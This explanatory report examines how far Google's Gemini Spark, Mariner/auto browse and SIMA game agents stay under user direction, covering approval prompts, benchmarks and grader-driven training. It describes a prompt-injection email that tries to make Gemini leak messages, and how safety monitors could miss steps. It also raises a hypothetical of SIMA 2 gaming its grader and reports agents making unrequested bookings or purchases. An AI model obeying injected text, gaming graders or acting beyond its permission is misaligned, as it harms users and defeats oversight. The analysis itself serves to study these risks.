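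The customer makes the decisions with the largest consequences. She sets the goal, lets Gemini into her account and approves the new contract. In between, Gemini chooses which statements to compare, which explanation to pursue and which tariffs to show her, and those choices affect what she later approves. Suppose the heat pump ran at 4 p.m. only during one cold week. The tariff that looks cheaper on last month's figures might cost her more over a year, and she wouldn't learn that from a box asking her to confirm the switch. The decision would still be hers, but she would be relying on an analysis she hadn't checked.

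Software also determines which decisions reach her. A component called the Action Safety Agent checks each action that would change something on a website or in a connected app against her original request and the steps taken so far. If the action has real-world impact, Gemini pauses for her confirmation. Google designed the check to apply even where she has told Gemini to "always allow" a site or app. Using a separate component to determine when Gemini asks is Google's remedy for the missed approvals that worried Feng and colleagues. This is better than relying on the agent's own judgement, but if the Action Safety Agent misclassifies a consequential step as routine, the customer won't see a prompt.

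Other safeguards protect against prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or email in the hope that an agent will follow them. A fake promotional email in the customer's inbox might tell Gemini to copy details from her other messages into a web link. Classifiers look for such instructions before the text reaches the part of Gemini that plans the work. Because Google expects them to miss some, fixed rules outside the model also restrict which addresses Gemini can open or send information to. Policy Guardian checks commands and scripts before they run, since even without an attacker, an agent may try an unsafe shortcut when an earlier step fails. Google's security teams tested the whole system before launch by planting injections in documents, emails and web pages, but they don't say in their account how often the attacks worked.

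### "Under your direction", and Google's warnings

In its launch announcement, Google described Spark as "taking action on your behalf, and under your direction", and it has used the phrase repeatedly since. In *Introducing Gemini Spark* (2026), a post for the Australian launch in July, Google writes that "Spark always operates under your direction". It explains that this means users choose whether to turn Spark on and which apps it connects to, and that it designed Spark to ask before high-stakes actions such as spending money or sending emails.

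Reports described a Google notice warning users that Spark might share their information or make purchases without asking. Google's later wording is milder. *Gemini Spark* (2026), a set of personal notes on the product, quotes a warning in use in October that the assistant may make purchases or share data with third parties "unexpectedly". In the late-October version of its help page, Google writes that Gemini is "designed to ask" before it buys something, sends a message, changes data or submits a web form, but that these safeguards don't guarantee protection against all risks.

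"Without asking" suggests that Google built Spark to buy things on its own authority, while "unexpectedly" suggests a malfunction. For purchases, the current documents consistently support the second reading, though a customer who finds a strange charge on her card has the same problem either way.

Google treats sharing information differently from making purchases. It states that when Spark acts for a user it "will share necessary info with third parties", which could include the user's name, contact details, files and preferences. The user can review the plan before a browser task begins, but Gemini chooses the sites. So the part of the reported notice about purchases now describes a fault, while the part about information still fairly describes how the product normally works.

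According to the help page, clicking Stop in Chrome's side panel stops the browsing but not necessarily the task. Gemini may try to continue another way, perhaps in the remote browser. To cancel the task, the user has to click a different Stop button in Spark's text box. Google also warns that if a scheduled task runs while the user is offline, she may not be able to stop an unintended action.

Google gives users conflicting ideas of how closely they should watch Spark. In its July post, it presented Spark as "an active partner" that gets work done "even while you're sleeping". On its help page, it tells users that their active supervision is their most important protection, but they can't supervise Spark while asleep. Google also tells them to avoid scheduling anything sensitive. That would resolve the conflict for someone who only schedules news digests and meal plans, but it helps less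 if someone wants Spark to handle their mail during a night flight.

Google's own use of "tool" varies. It calls the technology behind Spark "helpful and powerful tools" in a warning about risks on the help page, and it calls Tasks "a true AI agent rather than just a conversational tool" in a sales pitch on the product page. Wording from a warning and a sales pitch isn't much evidence of a considered position, but it suggests that the company's product writers don't feel bound by its leaders' vocabulary.

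### In use

In November Eric Hal Schwartz gave Gemini five chores for TechRadar's *Google just made its AI agent free*. Gemini found a garage that could change his oil and rotate his tyres in one visit, suggested times when his calendar was free, and booked the appointment after he approved. It filled in a form to return a sweater and asked whether to submit it, and he held off. It checked two parcels on the carriers' websites, found that one had been stuck for days, and drafted an email to the seller, which he approved. It also compared chargers and found two good options.

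The restaurant booking is harder to interpret. Within about ten minutes Schwartz had a table for Saturday and, he writes, "a few extra reservations for next month." He doesn't say whether he had asked for the extra ones. If he hadn't, Gemini made several bookings when it had permission for only one, and a restaurant would have been holding tables he didn't want.

An earlier trial, in May, found smaller faults. According to *Gemini Spark*, Sarah Perez of TechCrunch called the agent "actually pretty useful", but it gave her an invalid discount code and broken links, and it checked prices only every two weeks. Schwartz thought he might have finished his chores faster himself. The two journalists' tests, of a few errands each, show that Spark can complete ordinary jobs and that the approval prompts appear. They don't show how often it gets a job wrong or fails to ask for approval when it should.

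Engadget reports that United Airlines, Delta and Amazon have banned AI agents from shopping on their sites. Spark may therefore be unable to make a purchase even when the user has approved it.

### Who starts the work

Spark can start work at a set time, such as Monday morning, or when an email arrives. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* invites users to "put your workflows on autopilot" in this way. The main question Spark raises about the claim that AGI is a tool is whether the user is still directing work that starts like this.

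There is a good case that users direct what Spark does on the schedules they set. Someone who sets up a standing order at her bank has directed every payment that follows, because she chose the payee, the amount and the date. Many Spark schedules are just as specific. In one of Google's examples, Spark adds the details of each new flight or hotel confirmation to a spreadsheet, and the user can pause the schedule at any time. *Gemini Spark* supports this view of the product as a whole. It finds that Spark is proactive mostly through triggers that users define, and that Google doesn't describe it as continuously scanning their apps on its own.

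But some of the instructions Google recommends leave a great deal for Spark to decide. In the July post, Google suggests asking Spark to look every Friday for local events "that you think I'd be interested in" and to put up to three that it highly recommends straight into the calendar. The user hasn't chosen the events or said what makes one worth recommending. Similarly, if a bank customer left a standing order to give fifty pounds a month to whichever charity the bank thought she would like, she would have authorised every payment, but the bank would still be choosing her charities.

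So how much the instruction leaves for Gemini to fill in matters more than who starts a run. The age of the instruction matters too. A request typed this morning probably reflects what the user wants today, but a schedule from March may still be running in November, after she has changed jobs or given up concerts. Similarly, the Lisbon traveller's agent, which books hotels unattended, can follow her old instructions perfectly and still book a trip she no longer wants.

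For now, Google mostly lets Spark choose unsupervised where mistakes are easy to undo. A user can delete an unwanted concert from her calendar in seconds, but Spark would need her approval to buy the tickets. Todoist, a to-do list service that connects to Spark, tells its users that Google requires them to confirm every change manually. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the user is an approver when Spark proposes a purchase and closer to an observer when it fills her Friday evenings. "Under your direction" describes the purchase fairly well, but "with your permission" would be more accurate for the Friday evenings.

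Approval prompts don't catch what is left out by Daily Brief, a separate feature Google launched alongside Spark. Android Central's *Gemini's Daily Brief drops its subscription fee* explains that it scans a user's Gmail, calendar, connected apps and past chats, and sends her a summary each morning. Google says it works out her top priorities and organises them by importance. Daily Brief doesn't buy things or send anything to other people, so on most measures it is less of an agent than Spark. But it chooses what to include without the user telling it what to look for each day. If it omits a letter from her child's school about a deadline, she isn't asked to approve the omission and may not find out until the deadline has passed.

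In his May 2025 post, Hassabis wrote that Google was building AI that is "more personal, proactive and powerful". The full universal assistant would combine Astra's ability to watch and speak up with Spark's ability to act. For example, if a woman wearing the glasses opened her fridge, the assistant could notice that there was no milk and offer to order some, without her having scheduled the task or raised the subject. Under Google's present rules, it would ask her before paying.

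## Project Mariner and the agents that operate a browser

Spark can book a table at a restaurant that has no link to Google, because it can use the restaurant's website. It can do this through auto browse, a Chrome feature that drew on Project Mariner, a Google DeepMind research prototype. Mariner operated a browser roughly as a person does, by looking at the page and then clicking, scrolling and typing. Google shut Mariner down on 4 May 2026 and moved its technology into other products.

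A browser agent may take dozens of small actions to finish one errand, and its user can approve only a few of them. Whether she is still directing the work depends on how much those approvals affect what the agent does.

### From one tab to ten tasks

In *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (December 2024), Hassabis presented Mariner as an experimental Chrome extension for trusted testers. It worked from the pixels on the screen as well as the text, code, images and forms behind them. He acknowledged that it was slow and not always accurate. It could act only in the browser's active tab, so the user could see a wrong click as it happened, and it asked for final confirmation before sensitive actions such as a purchase.

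In May 2025 Google announced that American subscribers to its AI Ultra plan could have Mariner run up to ten tasks at once. Mariner now ran them on virtual machines. Google's *How to use Project Mariner* explains that a subscriber could watch a live view of each task, replay its steps, pause it or take over. When Mariner needed an answer from the subscriber, it paused the task and put it in a list headed "Needs attention". Someone running ten tasks would mostly supervise them through this list, since it would be hard to watch them all.

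Mariner also had a mode in which users chose the steps. They recorded their screens while doing a task and explaining it aloud, and Mariner turned the recording into a written procedure they could edit, reorder and run again. This is much closer to the ordinary meaning of "tool" than typing "book me a flight" and leaving the rest to the software.

In October 2025 Google released a specialised model, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, so that other developers could build such agents. Versions of it already powered Mariner and some features of Google Search. Auto browse followed in January 2026, for paying subscribers in the United States. Google's *The new era of browsing* says testers had used it to collect tax documents, get quotes from plumbers and renew driving licences. Auto browse reached Android phones in the United States in August, according to *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest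 Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026). It reached desktop computers in India in October, according to *Google expands Gemini in Chrome to Android in India* (Cubbins, 2026).

By then Google had shut down Mariner. The Decoder's *Google pulls back on browser AI* cites a March report by Wired that Google had moved some of the team to higher-priority projects. Browser agents were struggling to find users. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent fell from an initial four million weekly paying users to under one million within a few months, while coding agents were becoming more popular. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) adds that processing a stream of screenshots takes a lot of computing power, which can make these agents slow.

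Google gave up the separate product but kept developing computer use. In June 2026 it built the feature into Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model, as Quiros (2026) explains in *Introducing computer use in Gemini 3.5 Flash*. Developers no longer need a special model for it, and the agents they build can work in desktop and mobile software as well as browsers. Google has since added computer use to the Gemini app for Mac. According to Google's *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*, Gemini works in a separate background window, so the user can do something else or watch a live preview.

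### One pass through the loop

Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) describes how such an agent works. The developer's program and the model pass information back and forth:

1. The program sends the model the user's request, a screenshot and a history of recent actions.
2. The model returns a proposed action, such as a click or some text to type. For certain actions, including purchases, it also returns a request for the user's confirmation.
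3. A safety service outside the model assesses the proposal.
4. The program carries out the action, after the user has confirmed it if necessary.
5. The program sends back a new screenshot and the address of the current page, and the model proposes the next action.

The loop runs until the agent finishes the task, an error occurs, or a safety check or the user stops it.

Suppose the Lisbon traveller's agent is on a hotel's website. The screenshot shows an empty date field, so the model proposes clicking on it. The program clicks, and the next screenshot shows a calendar. The model proposes clicking on 21 May. Later, a screenshot shows a button marked "Pay €280", and this time the model's proposal to click comes with a request for confirmation.

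The model only proposes actions, and ordinary software carries them out, so every action can be checked before it runs. Developers can influence how often these checks happen, and they can also remove actions from the model's list. For one test, Google DeepMind removed the actions for opening a search engine and for going directly to another web address.

Google says in its *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) that it trained the model to recognise high-stakes actions, such as making purchases, downloading files and sending messages. Its terms forbid developers to bypass human confirmation where Google requires it. But the confirmation can come from "a developer or user", so the person confirming need not be the one whose money the agent is spending. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Quiros describes two optional safeguards for businesses. One requires explicit user confirmation, and the other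 stops a task when it detects a prompt injection. If a travel company builds a booking agent on Gemini, the company's setup may partly determine whether the traveller sees a prompt before the payment.

The model card also states that Gemini 2.5 Computer Use fell outside Google's Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from advanced models, because it could only operate browser and mobile interfaces. Google was treating it as a narrow system. That reasoning would not apply to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which also has the other capabilities of a general model.

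In Chrome, Google decides when to ask. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* sets out three kinds of check:

- The user reviews Gemini's plan and clicks "Start Task" before anything happens.
- Gemini may hand her the browser for steps such as completing a payment, accepting terms of service or creating an account.
- It aims to ask for confirmation before messages, forms and changes to data, as Spark does, and also before it schedules an event or opens a site with highly sensitive financial or health information.

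Handing the browser to the user is a stronger check than asking for confirmation. To book a hotel, for example, the user has to press the hotel's own button, usually on a page that shows the dates and price, instead of approving a summary the agent wrote.

### Test results

Hassabis announced Mariner with a score of 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites. This was the company's own figure, and he didn't say whether partly finished tasks earned credit. The score is now mainly of historical interest because the tasks go out of date. One was to find flights from Chicago to Paris on 17 February 2024, and another was to find the price of a purple iPhone 14 Plus.

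*Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) gives more detail about how Google DeepMind tested the model. Three people independently judged whether the agent had followed all the instructions and given a correct answer in each run. The majority view decided the result. Partial success didn't count, so an agent that booked the right hotel for the wrong night would fail.

Google DeepMind used this method on the Online-Mind2Web benchmark, whose organisers then validated the result. It used the same method on WebVoyager after moving the dates into the future and removing tasks that were no longer possible, which cut the set from 643 to 559. Browserbase, which provides browsers for AI agents, separately gave the Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models the same tasks on the same websites on the same day, and people judged the results.

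OSWorld, another benchmark, tests work across a whole desktop computer, which the 2025 model couldn't yet do. The Decoder's *Google bakes computer control directly into Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives the scores Google published in June 2026.

| Benchmark | Gemini system | Score | Whose figure | Does partial success count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Project Mariner (2024) | 83.5% | The company's own | Not stated |
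| WebVoyager, 559 tasks | 2.5 Computer Use (2025) | 88.9% | The company's own | No |
| WebVoyager | 2.5 Computer Use (2025) | 79.9% | Browserbase | Not stated |
| Online-Mind2Web | 2.5 Computer Use (2025) | 69.0% | The company's own, validated by the organisers | No |
| Online-Mind2Web | 2.5 Computer Use (2025) | 65.7% | Browserbase | Not stated |
| AndroidWorld (phone apps) | 2.5 Computer Use (2025) | 69.7% | The company's own | Not stated |
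| OSWorld | 3 Flash | 65.1% | The company's own | Not stated |
| OSWorld | 3.1 Pro | 76.2% | The company's own | Not stated |
| OSWorld | 3.5 Flash (2026) | 78.4% | The company's own | Not stated |

The 2025 model scored nine points lower on WebVoyager when Browserbase tested it. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the choice of tasks, the set-up, the judging or chance. Google DeepMind warns that self-reported WebVoyager scores are hard to compare because each company excludes different tasks. Gemini still came first in Browserbase's comparison, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 second at 71.4%.

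The OSWorld scores need similar caution. XLANG, the team behind the benchmark, fixed more than 300 problems in it, including ambiguous tasks and tasks broken by changes to websites. The team also keeps a list of results it has verified. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), an August copy of that list, includes no Google model among those tested without extra software. Gemini 3.1 Pro appears, at 78.3%, only as part of another company's agent framework, which can also act by writing code. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 72.1% on the same list but 78.4% in Google's comparison, where it tied with Gemini 3.5 Flash. The settings may have differed, but a six-point gap for one model is a good reason not to read much into small differences between Gemini and its competitors.

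Whether a benchmark gives partial credit also matters to someone who wants an errand done. Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) ranks agents on a later benchmark by partial score, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 46.7%. An agent could get that score by doing nearly half of every task and finishing none of them, in which case the traveller would still have no hotel room.

Journalists have also tried these agents. The Decoder's *Google's new Chrome AI agent is supposed to book trips* cites a test of AI browsers that The Verge ran in December 2025, the month before auto browse came out. None of the agents did complex tasks reliably, and even when ordering shoes they made mistakes or kept asking questions. Six months later, Gemini 3.5 Flash did better on a simpler request that didn't involve buying anything. In Android Authority's *Gemini 3.5 Flash can now see your screen, use your computer*, a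 reporter asked for the cheapest flights from New Delhi to Tokyo, and the model searched three booking sites and returned the best options.

### Fifty steps and ten tasks

Small error rates add up over a long task. Suppose a booking takes 50 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, the chance that the whole booking succeeds is

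$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

So an agent that gets 98% of its steps right would fail at nearly two bookings in three. To complete nine bookings in ten, it would need to get about 99.8% of its steps right.

Real agents can repair some of their errors because they get a new screenshot after every action. An agent that clicks on the wrong menu can see the mistake in the next screenshot and go back. If it repairs half its errors, it is in effect right 99% of the time, which raises its chance of completing the booking to about 60%. If it repairs nine in ten, the chance is about 90%. Extra steps do seem to help in the verified OSWorld results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 42.9% with a limit of 15 steps, 58.1% with 50 and 62.9% with 100, though some of that gain may come from tasks that need more steps.

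The assumption that errors are independent is also unrealistic, and dependent errors are sometimes harder to detect. Suppose the agent misreads the traveller's request and enters 12 May instead of 21 May. It may then do everything else correctly and find a good room within her budget for the wrong night. No later screenshot looks odd, because every page shows the date the agent entered. Unless the agent compares the booking with her original request, the next chance to catch the mistake is when she sees the payment page.

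Mariner allowed ten of these 50-step tasks to run at once, which makes 500 steps to check. At a 2% error rate, about ten steps will be wrong, and if no errors are corrected, the chance that all ten tasks succeed is about 1 in 24,000. If the user spent ten seconds on each step, the review would take 83 minutes, and she might as well do some of the errands herself. Auto browse allows AI Ultra subscribers up to 200 requests a day, which would be 10,000 steps at 50 steps each.

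Google advises users of auto browse, like users of Spark, to monitor their tasks, but this arithmetic makes that hard. Jacobs's article, *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"*, instead tells readers that they don't need to monitor the process, since Chrome will alert them when it needs permission. Someone running several tasks will probably do as Jacobs says. The requests for permission then become the user's main protection, even though Google designed them to supplement the user's own monitoring.

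### What an approval is worth

There is a good argument that a user who approves only a few chosen steps is still directing the agent. A homeowner doesn't watch her builder lay every brick, but she remains in charge because she agrees the plans, decides when something expensive comes up and inspects the work before paying. Auto browse similarly starts with a plan and pauses before the payment. Like Spark's, its checks come mostly where a mistake would be hard to undo, such as paying for a non-refundable room. Ten payments a day are few enough for a person to read properly.

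The argument depends on her reading the confirmation requests, and there are reasons to take Feng and colleagues' warning about rubber-stamping seriously here. Gemini may hand the browser back to the user to accept terms of service, which is probably the most familiar example of people agreeing to something they haven't read. Chrome's list of confirmations is also long. A single restaurant booking could need one to start the task, one to submit the form and one to add the dinner to her calendar, so ten bookings would produce thirty requests. Most would be fine, and after approving twenty correct ones she would have little reason to study the next. Google also lists unnecessary requests for the user to take over among Gemini's known mistakes, and these would get her used to clicking through even faster.

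These are reasons to expect careless approval, but they don't measure how often it happens. To find out, a company could have the agent put the wrong date on the payment page and count how many users approve it. Google reports no such trial in its model card or on its help pages for Mariner and auto browse, and the benchmarks test the agent without a user. TechRadar's Schwartz held off on one of Gemini's requests, but he was reviewing the product and had reason to pay attention.

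The prompt's content probably matters as much as its frequency. "Pay €280 to this hotel?" would let the traveller check the price but not the date. If the prompt also gave the dates of her stay, the cancellation terms and her original request, she could catch the mistake about 12 May in a few seconds. Even a good prompt wouldn't show her the hotels the agent had passed over, just as the electricity customer saw only the tariffs Gemini had picked out.

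On its help page for auto browse, Google tells users, "You're responsible for Gemini's actions during a task", and includes unexpected purchases. It also warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without the user's permission, so users may have to answer for payments they never had the chance to refuse. Holding the user responsible makes sense for an ordinary tool like a drill, whose owner decides where to make each hole, but it is harder to justify for an agent that picks its own steps. In *The new era of browsing*, Google promises that adding personal context to Chrome will turn browsing "from a general purpose tool into a trusted partner", but it still leaves all the responsibility with the user.

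Software can also monitor the agent, as the Action Safety Agent does in Spark. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that Google will monitor the reasoning and actions of Argon, its new frontier model, during tasks and can stop a task that goes beyond what the user intended. Such a monitor can check all 500 steps, which a person would get too bored to do. It could stop a booking that went wrong at step 30, a step the traveller would never have looked at. But it would have to infer what she intended from her instructions, so it could miss the same things the agent missed.

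## SIMA: agents that learn to act in video games

SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent) is a Google DeepMind research agent that carries out typed instructions inside 3D video games. The laboratory announced it in March 2024 and its successor, SIMA 2, in November 2025. Like a browser agent, SIMA views the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse, but a game, unlike a web page, keeps running between its actions. Some of SIMA 2's test tasks allow only three seconds, too little time for a person to approve each action, so players direct it almost entirely through their instructions. In one part of SIMA 2's training, Gemini models rather than people proposed the practice tasks and graded the attempts.

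### Screen in, keyboard and mouse out

With SIMA, Google DeepMind wanted an agent that would do what a person asked in any 3D game, whether or not that helped win it. DeepMind's earlier agents for Atari and Go learned to win, but when it announced SIMA, Google DeepMind (2024) wrote that the work "isn't about achieving high game scores".

SIMA, described in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024), receives the picture on the screen and an instruction such as "climb the ladder", and responds with key presses and mouse movements. It can't read the game's internal data, so it has to find the ladder in the picture. This makes learning harder, but it lets researchers connect the same agent to a new game without designing special controls. SIMA can also learn by imitating people, because they play with the same screen, keyboard and mouse.

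The researchers trained SIMA on recordings of people playing, with written descriptions of what the players were doing. They used more than ten environments, some built for research and others commercial games such as Goat Simulator 3. For vision, they started from existing image and video models and adapted the video models to game footage. SIMA learned over 600 skills, such as turning left or opening a map. It learned language from scratch, so it understood only words that appeared in the descriptions. It couldn't write, and its tasks were short.

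### What changed with Gemini

SIMA 2 is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's general model. The technical report *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) first measures how well ordinary Gemini models could play. They presumably knew what common objects in the games were, but they had trouble steering a character to them. Across the ten training environments, Flash-Lite succeeded at 3.2% of the automatically judged tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%, even after the researchers had put considerable work into the prompts.

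Most of the training data again came from people. In one setup, a participant played freely and then described what she had done. Her descriptions might not match what she had been trying to do, so the researchers also had people work in pairs. One person, the Setter, watched the game and gave live instructions, and the other, the Solver, carried them out. The researchers then cut most of the recordings into short stretches with one instruction each.

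Recordings like these contain no reasoning and little conversation with an agent, so Gemini Pro wrote thoughts and remarks to fit the action on the screen for a small number of good examples. The examples included moments when nothing happens, to teach the agent to stand still once it has finished.

The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the agent attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. Each task had a starting point in a game, an instruction and a programmed check for success. Participants proposed most tasks after exploring the area around a starting point, and the researchers removed those that people couldn't complete in time.

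The finished agent writes text, which a simple program converts into key presses, mouse movements, private reasoning or a message to the player. This gives it several abilities that the first SIMA lacked:

- It can reason about an indirect request. Told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it worked out that this meant the red one down the street.
- It can talk. A player of No Man's Sky asked what some egg-shaped objects were made of, and SIMA 2 walked over, read the label on the screen and answered that they were plants containing carbon. It can also ask a question when a request is ambiguous.
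- It can follow several steps in order, such as going up to the second floor, turning left into a particular room and fetching a headset from the end of the hall.

It also accepts sketches, emojis and instructions in French or Mandarin, although all its gameplay training was in English.

The agent lost some of Gemini's other abilities as it learned to play. Its scores were 8.4% lower than the original model's on a coding benchmark, 15.4% lower in mathematics and 19.5% lower in science. The SIMA Team call this a minor regression. A drop of nearly a fifth in science seems more than minor, though other researchers have found that training a model only on actions can destroy its ability to converse.

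For harder tasks, the team had Gemini Pro direct SIMA 2. Gemini Pro periodically reviews the recent video, writes a summary that serves as its memory, and sends SIMA 2 its next instruction. Together, the two models built a campfire from a diagram. In another trial, a player told them, "From now on, do the opposite of what I tell you." When the player asked the agent to close the inventory, it said it would open it. When the player remarked that it had been nice to play, it replied that it hadn't enjoyed playing at all. The agent was following the player's first instruction exactly, but someone who came in halfway through would have thought it was out of control.

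### How well it plays

A research environment can report whether an agent has lifted the right cube, but commercial games don't provide that information. For these games, the researchers wrote programs that look for messages on the screen, or had five people judge a recording of each attempt. They made the SIMA 2 tests stricter than earlier ones. A message often has to stay up for several seconds, so opening the right menu by accident and closing it doesn't count. Some tasks also limit what the agent may do after it succeeds, and in a sequence of tasks it has to complete every one.

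In the environments it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA and came close to experienced human players. It nearly matched them at interacting with things and moving objects, but did less well at gathering resources and at combat. To hunt a deer in Valheim, for example, a player usually has to crouch, approach from downwind, strike fast, and chase the deer if it runs. The comparison slightly favors the agent, because many of the human players ran out of time. They did better when the researchers removed the time limits.

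The researchers also ran SIMA 2 in two games it had never trained on, which is a better test of how general it is. These were ASKA, a Viking survival game from 2024, and Minecraft, where they used 50 kinds of task from the MineDojo benchmark.

| | Minecraft | ASKA |
|---|---|---|
| First SIMA | Completed 2 of 50 kinds of task | Mostly limited to basics such as opening the map |
| SIMA 2 | Completed 26 of 50 kinds of task | Success rate more than ten points higher than the first SIMA's |
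| People new to the game, first attempts | About 19% success on 16 tasks | About 32% success on 25 tasks |

The SIMA Team conclude that SIMA 2 is approaching the level of a person who has just started the game. They warn against making too much of the comparison, since people tended to fail because they ran out of time, and the agents because they explored badly. A more important difference is that people picked up a game's mechanics and layout within two or three tasks, so the researchers could use only their first attempts. SIMA 2 improved through repeated rounds of further training.

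SIMA 2 also got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game that requires players to use an unfamiliar suction device, with a researcher giving it instructions. It navigated photorealistic worlds generated by Genie 3, though the team gives no success rate for those trials. The team acknowledges that the agent still has trouble with very long tasks, precise movements and complicated scenes. Its memory is short because a longer one would slow it down.

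Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called the result interesting in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He said earlier attempts to train one system on several games hadn't succeeded, and that playing in real time from the picture alone was "hard mode".

### Practice tasks from Gemini

Recording people playing games is slow, and every new game needs more recordings. So the researchers had SIMA 2 practise in ASKA without any human demonstrations of that game. One Gemini model set the tasks and another graded its attempts.

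| Stage | What the models do | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The task setter looks at the running game and gives an instruction that SIMA 2 could probably carry out | Which game to use, and the prompt telling the task setter what to concentrate on |
| Attempt | SIMA 2 plays | Nothing during the attempt, though its basic skills come mostly from human players |
| Grade | The grader watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success | The scoring rubric, which the researchers adjusted to agree with people's preferences between pairs of videos |
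| Training | The scored attempts become data for training the next version of SIMA 2 | How to run the training |
| Next round | The task setter can use the scores to choose tasks that exercise weak skills | Whether to continue |

The researchers first left out the task setter and used a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries, opening a hut's menu and putting out a campfire. At the start, SIMA 2 scored 50 or more on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds, it scored at least 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for at least a few hours.

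In this part of the experiment, the same kind of Gemini grader provided the training scores and measured the improvement, so some of the gain could have come from SIMA 2 learning what the grader rewards. The rubric also deducts points for unnecessary actions, so an agent that goes straight to the berries might score higher than a person who stops to look around, even if both gather the berries.

In the full version, the task setter chose the tasks and was prompted to focus on skills that help a player advance. SIMA 2 had been struggling with ASKA's crafting menu, which looks very different from the menus in its training games, but learned to use it after the task setter gave it more practice. When the researchers then instructed the agent themselves, it got much further through the game than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. This is stronger evidence because the researchers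 could see in the game whether the agent had built a shelter, and relied much less on Gemini's opinion.

SIMA 2 also practised in Genie 3 worlds, mostly on tasks about finding things. It practised in city scenes, where one task was to find a lollipop in a sweet shop. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks, such as finding a red mushroom, which were set in natural landscapes where it hadn't practised. The Gemini grader gave these scores too, but the gains in the landscapes make it unlikely that SIMA 2 had merely memorised the cities.

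### Who sets the goal

A person who plays with SIMA 2 still tells it what to do after it has practised on Gemini's tasks. Practice affects an agent's abilities, but someone else can still decide what it does with them. Nothing in the experiment suggests that SIMA 2 formed its own goals, since a separate model set the tasks by following a prompt that people had written. SIMA 2 therefore stays within the "bounded autonomy" that Gabriel and colleagues ask of an assistant.

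If the driving school's software gives full marks for a quick glance in the mirror, its learners will go on glancing quickly for years, whoever is in the passenger seat. Similarly, suppose the Gemini grader gives a high score for putting out a campfire whenever the flames disappear from the picture. SIMA 2 could earn that score by turning the camera away. If a player later asked it to put out a fire, it would look in the other direction, even though the goal was clear. The SIMA Team report no such case. If one occurred, it would be a failure of direction caused by the grading, so nobody could find it by asking who gave the instruction.

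People direct the practice through the prompts and the scoring rubric rather than task by task. How well this works depends partly on how much of the practice they check. Anyone could read the fixed list of ASKA tasks in a few minutes. But the team hope for an agent that "could continue to invent and learn new tasks endlessly". Researchers would have to check a sample of those tasks, and they might not know that the agent had acquired a skill until it used it.

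A caption in Google DeepMind's November 2025 announcement, *SIMA 2*, describes the agent as improving "entirely independently of human-generated demonstrations and intervention". That overstates the agent's independence, because people calibrated the grader and wrote the task setter's instructions. Elsewhere the announcement describes future agents that learn with "minimal human intervention", which is closer to what happened with SIMA 2.

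Hassabis's July essay asks for safeguards on "recursively self-improving systems", which SIMA 2 resembles modestly at most. Its attempts at tasks help to train a more capable version of itself, but it gets better at things like chopping wood and using menus and has no part in designing its successor. Google DeepMind still names self-improvement as a particular reason for care. It released SIMA 2 only as a limited research preview, to a small group of academics and game developers.

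### One goal for 27 hours

In October 2026 three Google DeepMind researchers, Maxence Faldor, Satinder Singh and Roberta Raileanu, published a Minecraft experiment with Gemini 4 Argon, a general model not specially trained for games. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention*, they put four Argon agents into a new world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, without assigning roles or suggesting a strategy. The agents divided the work among themselves. One made tools, another gathered food, a third lit the portal to the dragon's realm, and a fourth built shelters and landed the final blow. It took them just over 27 hours, 2,783 short programs and 605 deaths, or about one death per agent every eleven minutes.

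SIMA 2 had managed roughly half of the short Minecraft tasks in its test, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the systems played differently. CDN's *Cuatro agentes de IA Gemini se pasan Minecraft sin ayuda humana* explains that the Argon agents wrote JavaScript for Mineflayer, a code library that controls a character and supplies structured information about its surroundings, instead of looking at a screen and pressing keys. The game was on its easy setting, and the researchers documented only one run. The experiment is good evidence of progress on keeping to a plan over a long task, one of SIMA 2's two main weaknesses, but it provides little evidence about the other, which is seeing and moving.

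These agents also received much less direction. The Setter in SIMA's training gave a new instruction every few moments, while the researchers gave these agents one goal, and the agents worked out how to pursue it for more than a day. A fifth agent, the Observer, checked for cheating and published reports.

Google DeepMind has put another general model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, into the worlds generated by its newer Genie 4. *Google DeepMind dévoile en aperçu de recherche Genie 4* describes how the model breaks a goal into steps, checks whether each action worked and changes the plan if the user steps in. These agents plan using the general models, whereas SIMA 2 needed a specially trained version of Gemini.

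### From games to robots

Robotics was part of the reason for SIMA from the start. Abi Raad and colleagues wanted agents to practise seeing and acting without the expense and danger of real robots. They point out that if an agent crashes a spaceship in a game, they can restart the game. The 2025 announcement calls SIMA 2 a significant step towards AGI and describes its skills as building blocks for "future AI assistants in the physical world".

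There is still little evidence that such skills will transfer to robots. SIMA 2 learned in games and could then navigate Genie 3's realistic scenes. The SIMA Team suggest that an agent of this kind might one day control a robot by keyboard and mouse, but they didn't try it. Togelius is open-minded about the idea, but he notes that "the real world is both harder and easier than video games".

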